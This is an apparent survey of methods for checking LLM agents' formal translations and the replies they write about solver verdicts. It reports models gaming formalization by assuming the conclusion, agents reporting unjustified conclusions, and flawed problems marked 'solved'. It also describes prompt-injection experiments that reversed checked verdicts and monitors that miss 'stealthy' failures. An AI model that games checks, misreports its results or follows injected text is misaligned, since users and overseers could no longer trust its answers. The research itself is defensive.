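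GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, did much better than GPT-5.2. As the only judge, GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83.3 percent of the statements from each of them, compared with 20.7 percent from itself without tools. In separate runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled. They attributed only four rejections to translation errors, and most of the others to the judge's mistakes or defective source statements. However, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and both Astra and Opus may have seen the textbooks in training.

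For programs, the formal statement is a specification, which defines the valid inputs and the correct outputs for each. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 percent, while three open-weight models got 21.5 to 25.5 percent. Newer models may do better. A model can solve a problem and still write a wrong specification for it. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong.

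In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 everyday logical reasoning problems into Lean and prove them. When the models did both in one pass, 87 to 99 percent of their output compiled, but the study did not measure an overall rate of faithful translation. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports that, of 50 reasoning steps that had passed a check by Z3, 46 were translated faithfully. In three of the other four, the translation was stronger than the original sentence. Proving the stronger claim also proves the original, so these three errors were harmless by themselves, but a later step could wrongly rely on the stronger claim.

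### Changing the statement until it works

Agents usually revise a formula after an error message, and the revision can change the formula's meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, showing the agent Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points. Nearly half of that gain came from statements that the judges rejected.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes software that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations for 2 percent of correct steps and 18 percent of incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched, and the translated step would not compile until the software corrected the error. The software made these corrections despite an instruction to keep the student's meaning, so the check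 was not much use for showing students those errors.

One remedy is to let the agent report that it has no proof. Kim and colleagues tested whether models would use this option by running each problem twice, telling them to prove "true" in one run and "false" in the other, or report failure. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one attempt can succeed. The models reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases, often correctly, since the requested answer was often wrong. Both proofs succeeded on only 3 to 11 problems per model and dataset, and some of those problems had contradictory premises or faulty labels.

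The results were worse when the researchers fixed the translation first and then asked for a proof. GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 cases, and in 59 of the 105 they analysed, it added the conclusion itself as an assumption. A program can catch this by comparing the formula before and after the proof attempt, and some agent systems freeze the formula for this reason.

The comparison does not catch errors made at the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "won the most medals at the last Olympics", which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was trivial and the answer was correct, but the comparison could not expose the error because the formula did not change between the two stages. Letting an agent refuse reduces the pressure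 to alter a formula, but does not reveal mistakes the agent hasn't noticed.

### Comparing independent translations

Two translations made separately are unlikely to contain the same accidental slip. A program can compare them as follows:

1. Two translators write formulas φ and ψ from the same English, without seeing each other's work.
2. The program matches their names, so that "x" in one formula and "feature_x" in the other mean the same thing.
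3. A solver looks for a setting that satisfies ¬(φ ↔ ψ), meaning that one formula is true and the other false.

"Unsatisfiable" means the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns a setting on which they disagree. If a second translator wrote the user's three rules correctly, the solver would return x on and y off. The agent could then ask, "Would x without y be acceptable?", which the user can answer without reading logic.

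Comparing the translations rule by rule is safer than comparing the lists as a whole. All contradictory formulas are logically equivalent, so two contradictory lists would pass as a whole even if their rules had nothing in common. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with mathematical statements. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent because both are provable, so a strong prover can "derive" each from the other without using it. With two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements that meant different things.

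Li and colleagues therefore allow a proof only to rearrange the logic, rewrite one expression as another using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken a statement. Their audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs. The method compares a translation with a trusted formal version of the statement, which a user with a new question rarely has. If that version contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes.

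Two language models can also share a misunderstanding. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) avoids this by deriving the second translation from a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar can produce several readings of an ambiguous sentence. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read a possibly different one. FOL-Proof accepts a formula that is equivalent to any of the readings, and abstains if it can't complete the comparison.

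On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a wrong formula, FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. When a reasoning program could answer only after FOL-Proof had approved every sentence of a problem, all its answers were correct, but it could answer only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 percent of the questions on three benchmarks. Clark and Katz also had to prepare special rules for each benchmark's style, so these results may not carry over to the way people write to an agent.

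FOL-Proof can also approve a grammatically possible reading that people rarely intend, such as taking "some cat is not black" to mean that no cat is black. It judges two formulas equivalent when Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", so a careful user would want a proof of that result too.

### Translating back and asking a judge

In back-translation, a model translates the formula back into English, and the user or another model compares the result with the request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper on turning written policies into formal rules, describes a version in which the model translating back sees only the formal rule. For the faulty feature formula, that model might write "x and y are both on or both off", which plainly differs from "y needs x". The paper also requires a separate check that every requirement in the original has a formal rule, because back-translating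 the existing rules cannot reveal a missing one.

Back-translation fails when the second model repeats the mistake or hides it. Clark and Katz tested a round trip from formula to English to formula. On one benchmark, the check approved 90 percent of correct formulas but rejected only 22 percent of wrong ones. On long sentences, it rejected almost everything, including 99 percent of the correct formulas. They used small, older models, and stronger ones may do better.

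An agent can also ask another model whether a formula matches the request. This method works on any request and can be quite accurate. Human reviewers agreed with about 96 percent of what Zhang and colleagues' two judges accepted. But when GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own program specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong.

A judge's alarms also become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

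e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a checker rejects 10 percent of correct translations and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how many translations are wrong. When 30 percent are wrong, 79 percent of the rejections are real errors. When only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent, so an agent that rewrites its formula after every rejection would mostly be rewriting correct formulas.

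### Trying cases with known answers

Users who can't read a formula often know how it should treat particular cases. If a user knows that x without y is acceptable, a program can set x to true and y to false in the clauses and immediately find that ¬x ∨ y rules out that case.

Agarwal and colleagues test specifications this way, using four kinds of case. Their illustration is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returns −1 if the number is absent:

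| Case | Example | Correct response | Faulty specification it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept | requires every number to be larger than the last |
| Invalid input | 3, 2, 3 | reject | checks only the list's length |
| Correct output | 24 is absent, answer −1 | accept | allows only positions in the list |
| Wrong output | first 20 in the list above, answer 3 | reject | allows any position that holds a 20 |

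Cases that a specification should reject are easy to forget, but leaving them out would have raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 57.8 percent to 76.6 percent. Many of these cases came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. Most users have no such collection, and they won't notice an error that none of their cases covers.

If a problem has exactly one answer, even an unknown one, a prover can help test its translation. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags a translation when Lean accepts proofs of two different answers. The method flagged 1.8 percent of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses proofs of a statement or of its negation. If the original step is known to be true and Lean accepts a proof that the translation is false, the translation must be wrong. Neither test catches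 a translation that changes the question into another with a single, consistent answer.

### Review by a person

Only someone who knows what the user wants can notice a requirement that the request left out. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), users review the formal specification with generated test cases, and their corrections guide the next translation. The test cases help people who would struggle to read the specification.

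Human review is not fully reliable either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed 76 to 91 percent of the time on 59 translations. In another part of the study, most reviewers accepted a translation that had lost the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement was false. A check in Lean was needed to confirm the error. Review also becomes impractical when a formula has millions of entries, as large optimization models do.

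### Certified rewriting of an optimization model

Agents also rewrite formal models to make them easier to solve, and the rewrite can change the question. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, present a checker for rewritten mixed-integer linear programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers). The certificate shows how to turn any feasible plan for either model into a feasible plan for the other that is no worse.

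In their example, an amount q of 0, 1 or 2 units passes through two links in a row. Opening the links costs 1 and 2, each open link can carry 2 units, and each delivered unit earns 2. The original model has an on/off variable for each link, a and b:

minimize a + 2b − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b

The agent replaces both with a single variable z:

minimize 3z − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2z

An original plan becomes a new one by keeping q and setting z to 0 if q is 0, and to 1 otherwise. If q is at least 1, both links were already open, so the cost stays the same. If q is 0, closing the links cannot raise the cost. A new plan becomes an original one by keeping q and setting a and b to z, which leaves the cost unchanged. The original model allows some wasteful plans that the new one doesn't, such as opening a link and sending nothing. But neither model has a plan that costs less than the other's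 best plan, so the two optimal costs are equal.

RPX accepted an agent's rewritten version of all 240 problems in a standard collection, the largest with 27.3 million nonzero coefficients. Checking took a median of 0.312 seconds and a maximum of 57.8 seconds. The checker also rejected all 12,544 certificates that the researchers had made invalid. The researchers prepared the valid certificates after choosing the rewritten models, so the experiment does not show how often an agent could produce both unaided.

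An accepted certificate removes the need to trust the agent's rewriting, but the original model still has to express what the user wants. Bai and colleagues write that translation from ordinary language needs separate validation. If the agent's first model wrongly requires x and y to go together, a correctly certified rewrite preserves the mistake. The software can also perform translations that are easy to miss. Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) warn in *ProofSketcher* that converting to a solver's input format is a common source of subtle errors.

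### Is a certificate beside the point?

One view is that certificates protect the solving step, which needs protection least. Solvers sometimes return wrong verdicts, but the measurements above suggest that translation errors are far more common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that incomplete specifications limit verification more than the power of the verifier does. A valid proof of the wrong formula may even do harm, because users who see the word "verified" may be less likely to look further.

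The other view is that a certificate makes review manageable. A sceptical user no longer has to worry about the solver's search and can review only the formula, which may be a few lines long even when the proof is enormous. If the formula is reused, the review doesn't have to be repeated. An engineer could review a manufacturer's product rules once, and the manufacturer could then certify the answers to thousands of customers' questions, although the agent would still have to translate each customer's choices correctly.

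The second view is more convincing when the formula is short or reused and someone competent reads it. When a user who can't read clauses asks a single question, the first view is closer to the truth unless the agent also tests its translation. In the two-feature case, that test could be simple. The agent could use fixed templates to turn the clauses behind the verdict into English rules, and the user would see "x needs y", a rule they never gave.

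## From a checked verdict to the sentence the user reads

Suppose the agent has written the right four clauses for the two features, the solver has returned "unsatisfiable" and the checker has accepted the proof. The language model then writes the reply. The checker examined the clauses, the verdict and the certificate before the reply existed, so its acceptance cannot cover what the reply says. If the model writes "The check went through, so you can switch both features on", the user gets a wrong answer even though every formal step was correct.

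Huang and Deng call this weak point the narration gap. They describe it formally and then measure how easily misleading text can exploit it.

### The map from verdict to answer

Huang and Deng write the meaning of a verdict as a function ρ, which gives the answer that belongs to each verdict. For the two features:

- ρ(unsatisfiable) = "no setting works"
- ρ(satisfiable) = "some setting works"

In their experiments, the formula describes a violation, so "unsatisfiable" maps to "yes" instead. Whoever writes the formula can fix ρ at the same time, before the solver runs.

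Let v be the checked verdict and a the reply. Huang and Deng read two things from the reply: the verdict it states, v̂(a), and the conclusion it draws, ê(a). Narration is faithful when ê(a) = ρ(v). For the two features, where v is "unsatisfiable", there are four possibilities:

| Verdict stated in the reply | Conclusion in the reply | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | no setting works | faithful |
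| satisfiable | no setting works | faithful, although it misstates the verdict |
| satisfiable | some setting works | "compliant" failure |
| unsatisfiable | some setting works | "stealthy" failure |

A stealthy failure is the harder one to notice. Someone who compares the reported verdict with the solver's log will find that they match.

### What a monitor has to compare

A monitor is a program that watches the agent and flags wrong replies. Huang and Deng consider three kinds:

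- A verdict monitor compares the verdict stated in the reply with the checked verdict. It misses stealthy failures, which state the verdict correctly.
- A consistency monitor compares the conclusion with the verdict stated in the same reply. It misses compliant failures, in which the two agree because both are wrong.
- A conclusion monitor compares the conclusion with ρ(v), and catches both.

However they are programmed, the verdict monitor and the consistency monitor cannot catch every wrong conclusion without also rejecting some faithful replies. The verdict monitor receives the same input, "unsatisfiable" twice, from a faithful reply and a stealthy failure, so it cannot accept one and reject the other. The consistency monitor receives "satisfiable" and "some setting works" from a compliant failure, the same input it would receive from a faithful reply about a satisfiable formula. A monitor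 therefore needs both the conclusion and the checked verdict to catch every wrong conclusion while accepting faithful replies.

To compare them, the monitor must compute the correct conclusion, ρ(v), which it could show directly to the user. Huang and Deng call a program that does this an enforcer, and prove that a perfect monitor exists exactly when a perfect enforcer does.

Most of this follows from the definitions and two assumptions. The first is that the formula and ρ match the user's question, so that the right verdict gives the right answer. This is the more doubtful assumption, since agents often mistranslate questions. The second is that the solver decides the formula correctly and the checker accepts only correct verdicts. Given both, ρ(v) is true, and a system that prints ρ(v) gives the right answer whatever the model writes. The conclusion monitor catches every wrong conclusion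 because a wrong conclusion is defined as one that differs from ρ(v). The useful part of the theory is its account of what the other two monitors miss.

The theory also assumes that a program can identify what a reply concludes. This was easy in the experiments because the models had to end with two lines in a fixed format, but it is harder with ordinary prose. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* describes an automatic grader that ignored negation. It flagged honest reports of errors because they contained the word "submitted", and it missed claims of success that no tool output supported.

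Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a more careful monitor for prose. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models translate the question and the reply into logic, and an SMT solver checks the result against an organisation's rules. Suppose the rules grant parental leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they qualify and the reply is "yes", the solver confirms it.

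The software measures confidence by how many of the translations agree, and AWS acknowledges that the translations may contain errors. A "valid" result covers only the claims that the models translated. In one AWS example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The claim might pass if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake.

In theory, a perfect monitor and a perfect enforcer are equivalent, but the enforcer is much easier to build because it never has to interpret the model's prose.

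### Misleading text in the model's context

To measure the gap, Huang and Deng generated formulas with 8 or 10 variables, half of them satisfiable, and solved them with Z3. They confirmed each "satisfiable" verdict by checking the assignment and each "unsatisfiable" verdict by trying every possible assignment, at most 1,024 per formula. The model received the formula, the checked verdict and an explanation of what each verdict meant, and only had to report the result.

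In the attack runs, the researchers also added text supporting the opposite conclusion, either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. An outsider could do the same by editing a document that an agent reads. Some versions contained a direct order to the model, while others were disguised as a correction or a colleague's remark.

Without misleading text, the five open models reached only 4 wrong conclusions in 240, all from Llama. With misleading text, they reversed 295 of 480 conclusions, or 61 percent. Huang and Deng then added a warning to the models' instructions that the formula and notes were untrusted and that the verdict took precedence. The warning reduced the reversals to 68 of 480, or 14 percent.

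| Model | Conclusions reversed, no warning | Conclusions reversed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% |

The warning made reversals rarer but no easier to detect. Stealthy failures made up 57 percent of reversals without the warning and 53 percent with it, so a verdict monitor would have missed about half in both cases. The warning also worked less well against text written to counter it. One such text reversed 43 percent of conclusions despite the warning, and another reversed 22 percent.

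In a separate test, a user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand. Llama contradicted the checked verdict 62 percent of the time, while gpt-oss-20B never gave in. But gpt-oss-20B was the model most easily misled by text in the formula or a note. Developers who test only how an agent handles insistent users could therefore think it is more reliable than it is.

Huang and Deng argue that the models did more than follow instructions, because the most effective text, which reversed 71 percent of conclusions, contained no command. But that text included a polite request about wording, and the subtle texts as a group worked no better than the blatant ones (59 percent versus 64 percent). The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show whether the models followed an instruction or accepted a false statement as true.

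The 61 percent figure shows that the gap can be exploited, but it doesn't measure how often the gap misleads users in practice. Huang and Deng tested only models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and no frontier systems. They used a handful of texts they wrote themselves, and every question had a yes-or-no answer. A real reply might exaggerate a result or leave out a condition, and their scoring would not detect either error.

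### Newer models without an attacker

The closest evidence about stronger models comes from a test with no attacker and no solver verdict. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each with an impossible detail. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the loads, the left end should lift by 3.49 millimetres, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. The models had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

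Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". A program that read only the status would have treated these 11 as ordinary solutions. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 of its flawed problems.

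These replies are less alarming than stealthy failures, because a person who read them in full would learn about the flaw. The models may also have taken "solved" to mean solving the version that made sense. In a later test of four models, Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a description of the flaw. Three models rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

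The study shows that the prose and the formal status in one reply can disagree. A fixed field for the conclusion is therefore not enough if the model fills it in, so a program has to fill it in from the verdict. The study doesn't show whether a misleading note would make a frontier model reverse a checked verdict.

### Letting a program write the conclusion

In the design that Huang and Deng recommend, a program generates the conclusion and the model no longer has any say in it. The model can still write an explanation, which the software labels as commentary. For the two features, this could work as follows:

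1. Once the clauses are final, the program stores a sentence for each possible outcome. For "unsatisfiable", it is "No setting obeys all four rules." For "satisfiable", it is "This setting obeys all four rules", followed by the values of x and y. If the solver runs out of time or the checker rejects the certificate, it is "There is no checked answer."
2. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" with its two-line proof, and the checker accepts.
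3. The program selects the first sentence and displays it, with the four rules, in a part of the screen that the model cannot write to.
4. The model's own text appears underneath, with the label "Commentary, not checked".

If a misleading note persuades the model that both features can be on, the model may repeat that claim in its commentary, which will then contradict the generated sentence above it. Huang and Deng's proof that the reversal rate falls to zero applies only to the generated sentence. A user who skips that sentence and reads the longer, friendlier commentary can still get the wrong answer.

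In 2023, Logic-LM already used fixed rules to generate some conclusions, such as turning "entailment" into "True". For puzzles about the order of objects, its solver returned every possible arrangement, and a program compared each multiple-choice option with the list. This was practical because the tests supplied the options. A user's own question doesn't come with options, so somebody has to write the possible answers in advance.

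The label on the checked part also has to be hard to fake. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a method for figures taken from official data. The model tags each number with the name of an entry in the data, and the program that displays the reply compares the number with that entry. If they match, the program adds a verification mark. Every other number stays unmarked or gets a warning. The program ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types, so neither the model nor an attacker can create a mark by writing one.

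For example, the model may write that the Philippine economy grew by 5.7 percent in 2024 and tag the number with the matching World Bank entry. The check only tests whether the number matches the entry, so the same tagged number would pass in a sentence about Vietnam, though the details behind the mark would name the Philippines. Solatorio also warns that users may take a mark on one number as a guarantee of the whole reply. They could make the same mistake when a checked sentence appears above unchecked commentary.

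### A test with many possible conclusions

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, apply the design to agents that review records, where several conclusions of different strength may be possible. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a software vulnerability report is ready for investigation. The rules could require a description plus either a severity rating with an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or a link to a published advisory.

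PRIME fixes these rules before the agent checks anything, so the agent cannot relax them after a check fails. A separate program records each result, rejects any conclusion that the results do not justify and writes the permitted one from a template. Text copied from a record can fill a gap in the template only if it is short and uses a limited set of characters, which prevents the copied text from adding a sentence that looks like one of PRIME's own findings.

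An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B was given all the rules and its own results on 480 tasks, with no restrictions on what it could report. It reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 percent of the tasks, including 67 conclusions that its recorded results had already ruled out. With PRIME in control, the rate was zero, which was guaranteed because conclusions were scored by the same rules that PRIME enforced and every check was exact. The 26.7 percent rate is more informative because it shows that giving a model the correct rules and results does not ensure that it reports what follows from them.

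On its own, refusing unjustified conclusions lowered the agent's average score for correct conclusions from 38.0 to 30.1 out of 100, because the agent often stopped before doing enough checks to justify a stronger conclusion. When PRIME identified which checks could still help, the score rose to 45.5. When it also ran the remaining checks itself, the score reached 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

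The generated conclusion can still be wrong if the program receives a wrong result. When a language model judged passages of text in place of some exact checks, PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6 percent of 240 tasks. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first reduced this to 0.8 percent.

### Questions that the verdict does not answer

A program can generate answers other than yes or no, as long as the checked result contains them. If the user asks which setting works, the program can print the assignment that the checker accepted. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) extends this to questions about tables, such as which state has the highest HIV rate. The model proposes a state and a proof, based on recorded table look-ups, that this state has the highest rate. If Lean accepts the proof, the software takes the state's name from it and displays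 the name. Otherwise, the system declines to answer.

Ren's system answered all 120 test questions correctly when given the formal version of each one, compared with 114 for the same model using the same tools without proofs. When models had to write the formal version themselves, they made translation errors on 1.7 or 3.3 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

Suppose the user with two features asks, "Which rule should I drop?" Two companies could send the agent the same four rules and need different answers. At the first, "never both" is left over from an old version of the product and dropping it does no harm, so the company should drop it. At the second, the two features together overheat the battery, so "never both" has to stay. That company would rather sell the product with neither feature on, so it should drop "at least one is on". The clauses, verdict and proof are the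 same for both companies, so a program given only these must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

Huang and Deng write that no defence applied to the output can keep the reversal rate below 100 percent for such questions. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the verdict cannot settle the question, because an engineer who knows about the battery could still catch bad advice.

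The program can still list the possible corrections, but the recommendation has to stay in the commentary unless the user supplies the missing information in a form the solver can use. The second company could declare that the "never both" rule must stay and assign a penalty for dropping each of the others. The solver could then look for the change with the lowest penalty, and a certificate could prove that no other change has a lower one. If the company says only "Do whatever is sensible", the agent has to guess the penalties, and a certificate based on those guesses cannot show that the company would have chosen the same ones.

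## What it costs to produce and check proofs

A company that sets penalties for dropping its rules can get a certificate that no change is cheaper than the one proposed. Proofs of this kind, that nothing better exists, are among the most expensive to check. The price of a certified answer has four parts:

- The solver runs longer because it writes out its reasoning as it searches.
- The proof takes up disk space or has to travel over a network.
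- The checker needs time and memory to go through the proof.
- Somebody has to build a solver that writes proofs and a checker that reads them.

The first three costs arise with every answer, and the fourth only once per solver. They can differ greatly. For example, a checker may take all night to confirm a proof that a solver wrote in minutes.

### Two measurements for optimization

Vandesande and colleagues added proof logging to MaxCDCL, a leading solver for MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT. MaxCDCL uses branch and bound, which means it explores one set of guesses at a time and abandons a set once it can show that nothing there beats the best solution found so far. They ran it on problems from a 2024 MaxSAT competition, with one processor core, one hour and 32 GB of memory per problem. It solved 701 problems without logging and 695 of those with it. The median slowdown was 19 percent,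 but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long.

A small example from the paper shows why logging is usually cheap. Four features x₁ to x₄ cost 3, 5, 5 and 6, and the best solution so far costs 7. The solver has guessed that y₁ and y₂ are on. It finds that y₁ forces at least one of x₁ and x₂ on, and that y₂ forces at least one of x₃ and x₄ on. That costs at least 3 + 5 = 8, so the solver abandons the branch. To justify this, it logs the two findings as clauses, multiplies them by 3 and 5, and adds them:

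3¬y₁ + 5¬y₂ + 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + 5x₄ ≥ 8

A better solution can cost at most 6, so 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + 5x₄ ≤ 6. That leaves 3¬y₁ + 5¬y₂ ≥ 2. Dividing by 5 and rounding up gives ¬y₁ + ¬y₂ ≥ 1, so y₁ and y₂ can't both be on. Vandesande and colleagues prove that combining k findings takes at most 3n + 2k + 1 steps, where n is the number of features with a cost. Here that is at most 17.

The large slowdowns seem to come from another part of the solver. The solver sometimes uses a large diagram to translate the requirement for a better solution into clauses, and the log must then include a definition of every node in that diagram. Each definition grows with the number of features that have a cost.

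The median check with VeriPB took 42.94 times as long as solving, which Vandesande and colleagues consider too slow for practical use. The checker had ten hours and 64 GB of memory for each proof. It confirmed 485 of the 695 proofs, ran out of time on 202 and out of memory on 8. If the median covers only the completed checks, the typical ratio is higher. At the median ratio, checking would exceed the ten-hour limit for any problem that took more than 14 minutes to solve.

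The example shows part of the reason. The solver uses specific constraints to derive that y₁ forces x₁ or x₂ on, but it logs only the resulting clause, without hints that identify those constraints. The checker then has to search all the constraints in force for a justification.

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that alternates between two programs. One finds constraints that every solution must meet, and the other computes the setting with the lowest objective value that meets all the constraints found so far. No solution can have a lower value than that setting, so when a known solution has the same value, it must be optimal. The tests used 1,786 optimization problems with inequalities over on/off variables, a broader class than MaxSAT.

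The second program is usually a commercial solver such as Gurobi, which calculates with rounded numbers and provides no proof that VeriPB could check. Ihalainen and colleagues used Gurobi for most of the solving and called RoundingSat, which does log its proofs, only to confirm the final bound. Logging slowed solving by 10.7 percent at the median and 100 percent at the 90th percentile. Checking a proof took a median of 5.88 times as long as solving the problem. The checker confirmed 712 of 741 proofs within ten hours.

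The 10.7 percent doesn't include the larger loss from giving up the fastest solver. With Gurobi alone, the method solved 951 problems within an hour each. The version that can log proofs solved 746, about a fifth fewer, even with logging turned off.

In return, the proof-logging runs exposed solver errors. Gurobi wrongly claimed optimality nine times, on four of the problems. Some of those claims must concern the intermediate problems that this method creates, so the count does not measure how often Gurobi gives users a wrong final answer. SCIP also returned four wrong results in its exact mode, which avoids rounding, so exact arithmetic does not remove the need for a proof.

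### A ten-minute job

Suppose an optimization job takes ten minutes without a proof. Applying the two sets of medians gives these times:

| | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|
| Solving without a proof | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Solving with a proof | 11.9 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 8.5 hours | 65 minutes |

The table is only illustrative. Individual jobs vary widely around the medians, and the two studies used different problems and machines, so it doesn't show that the hitting-set method takes less time. In both cases, though, checking would add a delay the user would certainly notice, while the delay from logging would be barely noticeable.

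### SAT proofs check faster than they solve

For SAT, by contrast, checking a proof takes less time than finding it. Szeider measured a 58.7 GB certificate for a graph-colouring problem. The solver CaDiCaL took 294 minutes to find the answer, and three checkers took between 11 and 54 minutes to confirm it. LRAT certificates contain hints, so the checker doesn't have to search.

The table compares these checkers and a fourth on this certificate and a smaller one of 276 MB. "Verified" means somebody has proved the checker accepts only correct proofs.

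| Checker | Verified | Processor time, 276 MB | Elapsed time, 58.7 GB | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 0.7 seconds | not reported | a verdict |
| lrat-check | no | 2.8 seconds | 10.8 minutes | a verdict |
| cake_lpr | yes | 8.3 seconds | 43 minutes | a verdict |
| Szeider's Lean importer | yes | 13.1 seconds | 54 minutes | a Lean theorem |

The verified checker lrat_isa was the fastest on the smaller certificate, though it had the advantage of reading a compact binary version. The Lean importer took 10.8 seconds to read the same binary version, about 15 times as long, but it produces a theorem that other proofs can build on. Lean also uses about 1.5 GB of memory before it reads any certificate.

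Philipp also found that a verified checker need not be slow. On 64 large proofs, Philipp's verified LRAT checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one thread, and on eight threads it took 0.38 of lrat-trim's time. It was about 12 times faster than lrat-check and 8 times faster than cake_lpr. These figures imply that cake_lpr is faster than lrat-check, but Szeider found the opposite, so rankings probably depend on the proofs and the machine. Philipp calls the timings indicative because they come from one laptop that was busy with other work. Philipp also found that lrat-check accepts some "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable, which is a reason to avoid it whatever its speed.

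SMT proofs fall in between. Philipp collected 3,726 queries that Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, had sent to Z3. Checking Z3's answers and confirming that the queries matched what Verus intended took 1,345 seconds on four threads, compared with the 1,405 seconds Verus took to verify the same programs. The ratio varied widely between programs. For one, the checks took about seven times as long as the verification (545 seconds against 75), and for another, little more than half as long (743 against 1,291).

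### Storing and sending proofs

CaDiCaL wrote between 6 and 17 GB of certificates per hour of processor time in Szeider's five case studies. At that rate, a ten-minute job produces 1 to 3 GB, too much to attach to a chat message but easy to download. For one study, about placing queens on a chessboard, Szeider compressed 566 GB of certificates to 96 GB.

Checking a certificate while the solver writes it saves storage, but not necessarily time. For the 58.7 GB certificate, solving and checking at the same time took 347 minutes, almost exactly as long as doing one after the other (294 minutes to solve and 54 to check). Whenever the checker fell behind, the connection between the programs filled up and the solver had to wait.

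Memory can be a tighter limit than disk space. The Lean importer keeps a numbered slot for every clause, even after the solver deletes the clause and leaves the slot empty. For a 491 GB certificate, these slots pushed memory use to 23 GB. Clearing the empty slots at intervals reduced it to 3.67 GB but used 45 percent more processor time. Clearing them too often wastes processor time. On the 58.7 GB certificate, 41 clearings took 3,000 seconds of processor time in total and 2,668 clearings took 11,300, with hardly any difference in memory use.

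### The largest proofs

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They showed that this is impossible, with a DRAT proof that took up almost 200 TB. Few people could download that, so the project page offered a 68 GB archive of the cases into which the researchers had split the problem. Szeider reports that the link to the archive was dead by August 2026. Keeping a large proof available takes ongoing work, but sceptics can't check a certificate they can't obtain.

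Better solvers and hardware have reduced the processor time needed to repeat such work. In 2010 Tanbir Ahmed spent 13.6 years of processor time showing that 312 is the smallest n for which every red and blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. Szeider solved the problem again in 4,045 hours, producing 25.9 TB of certificates, and imported them into Lean in another 1,087 hours. Solving and checking together took about seven months of processor time, less than a twentieth of Ahmed's computation.

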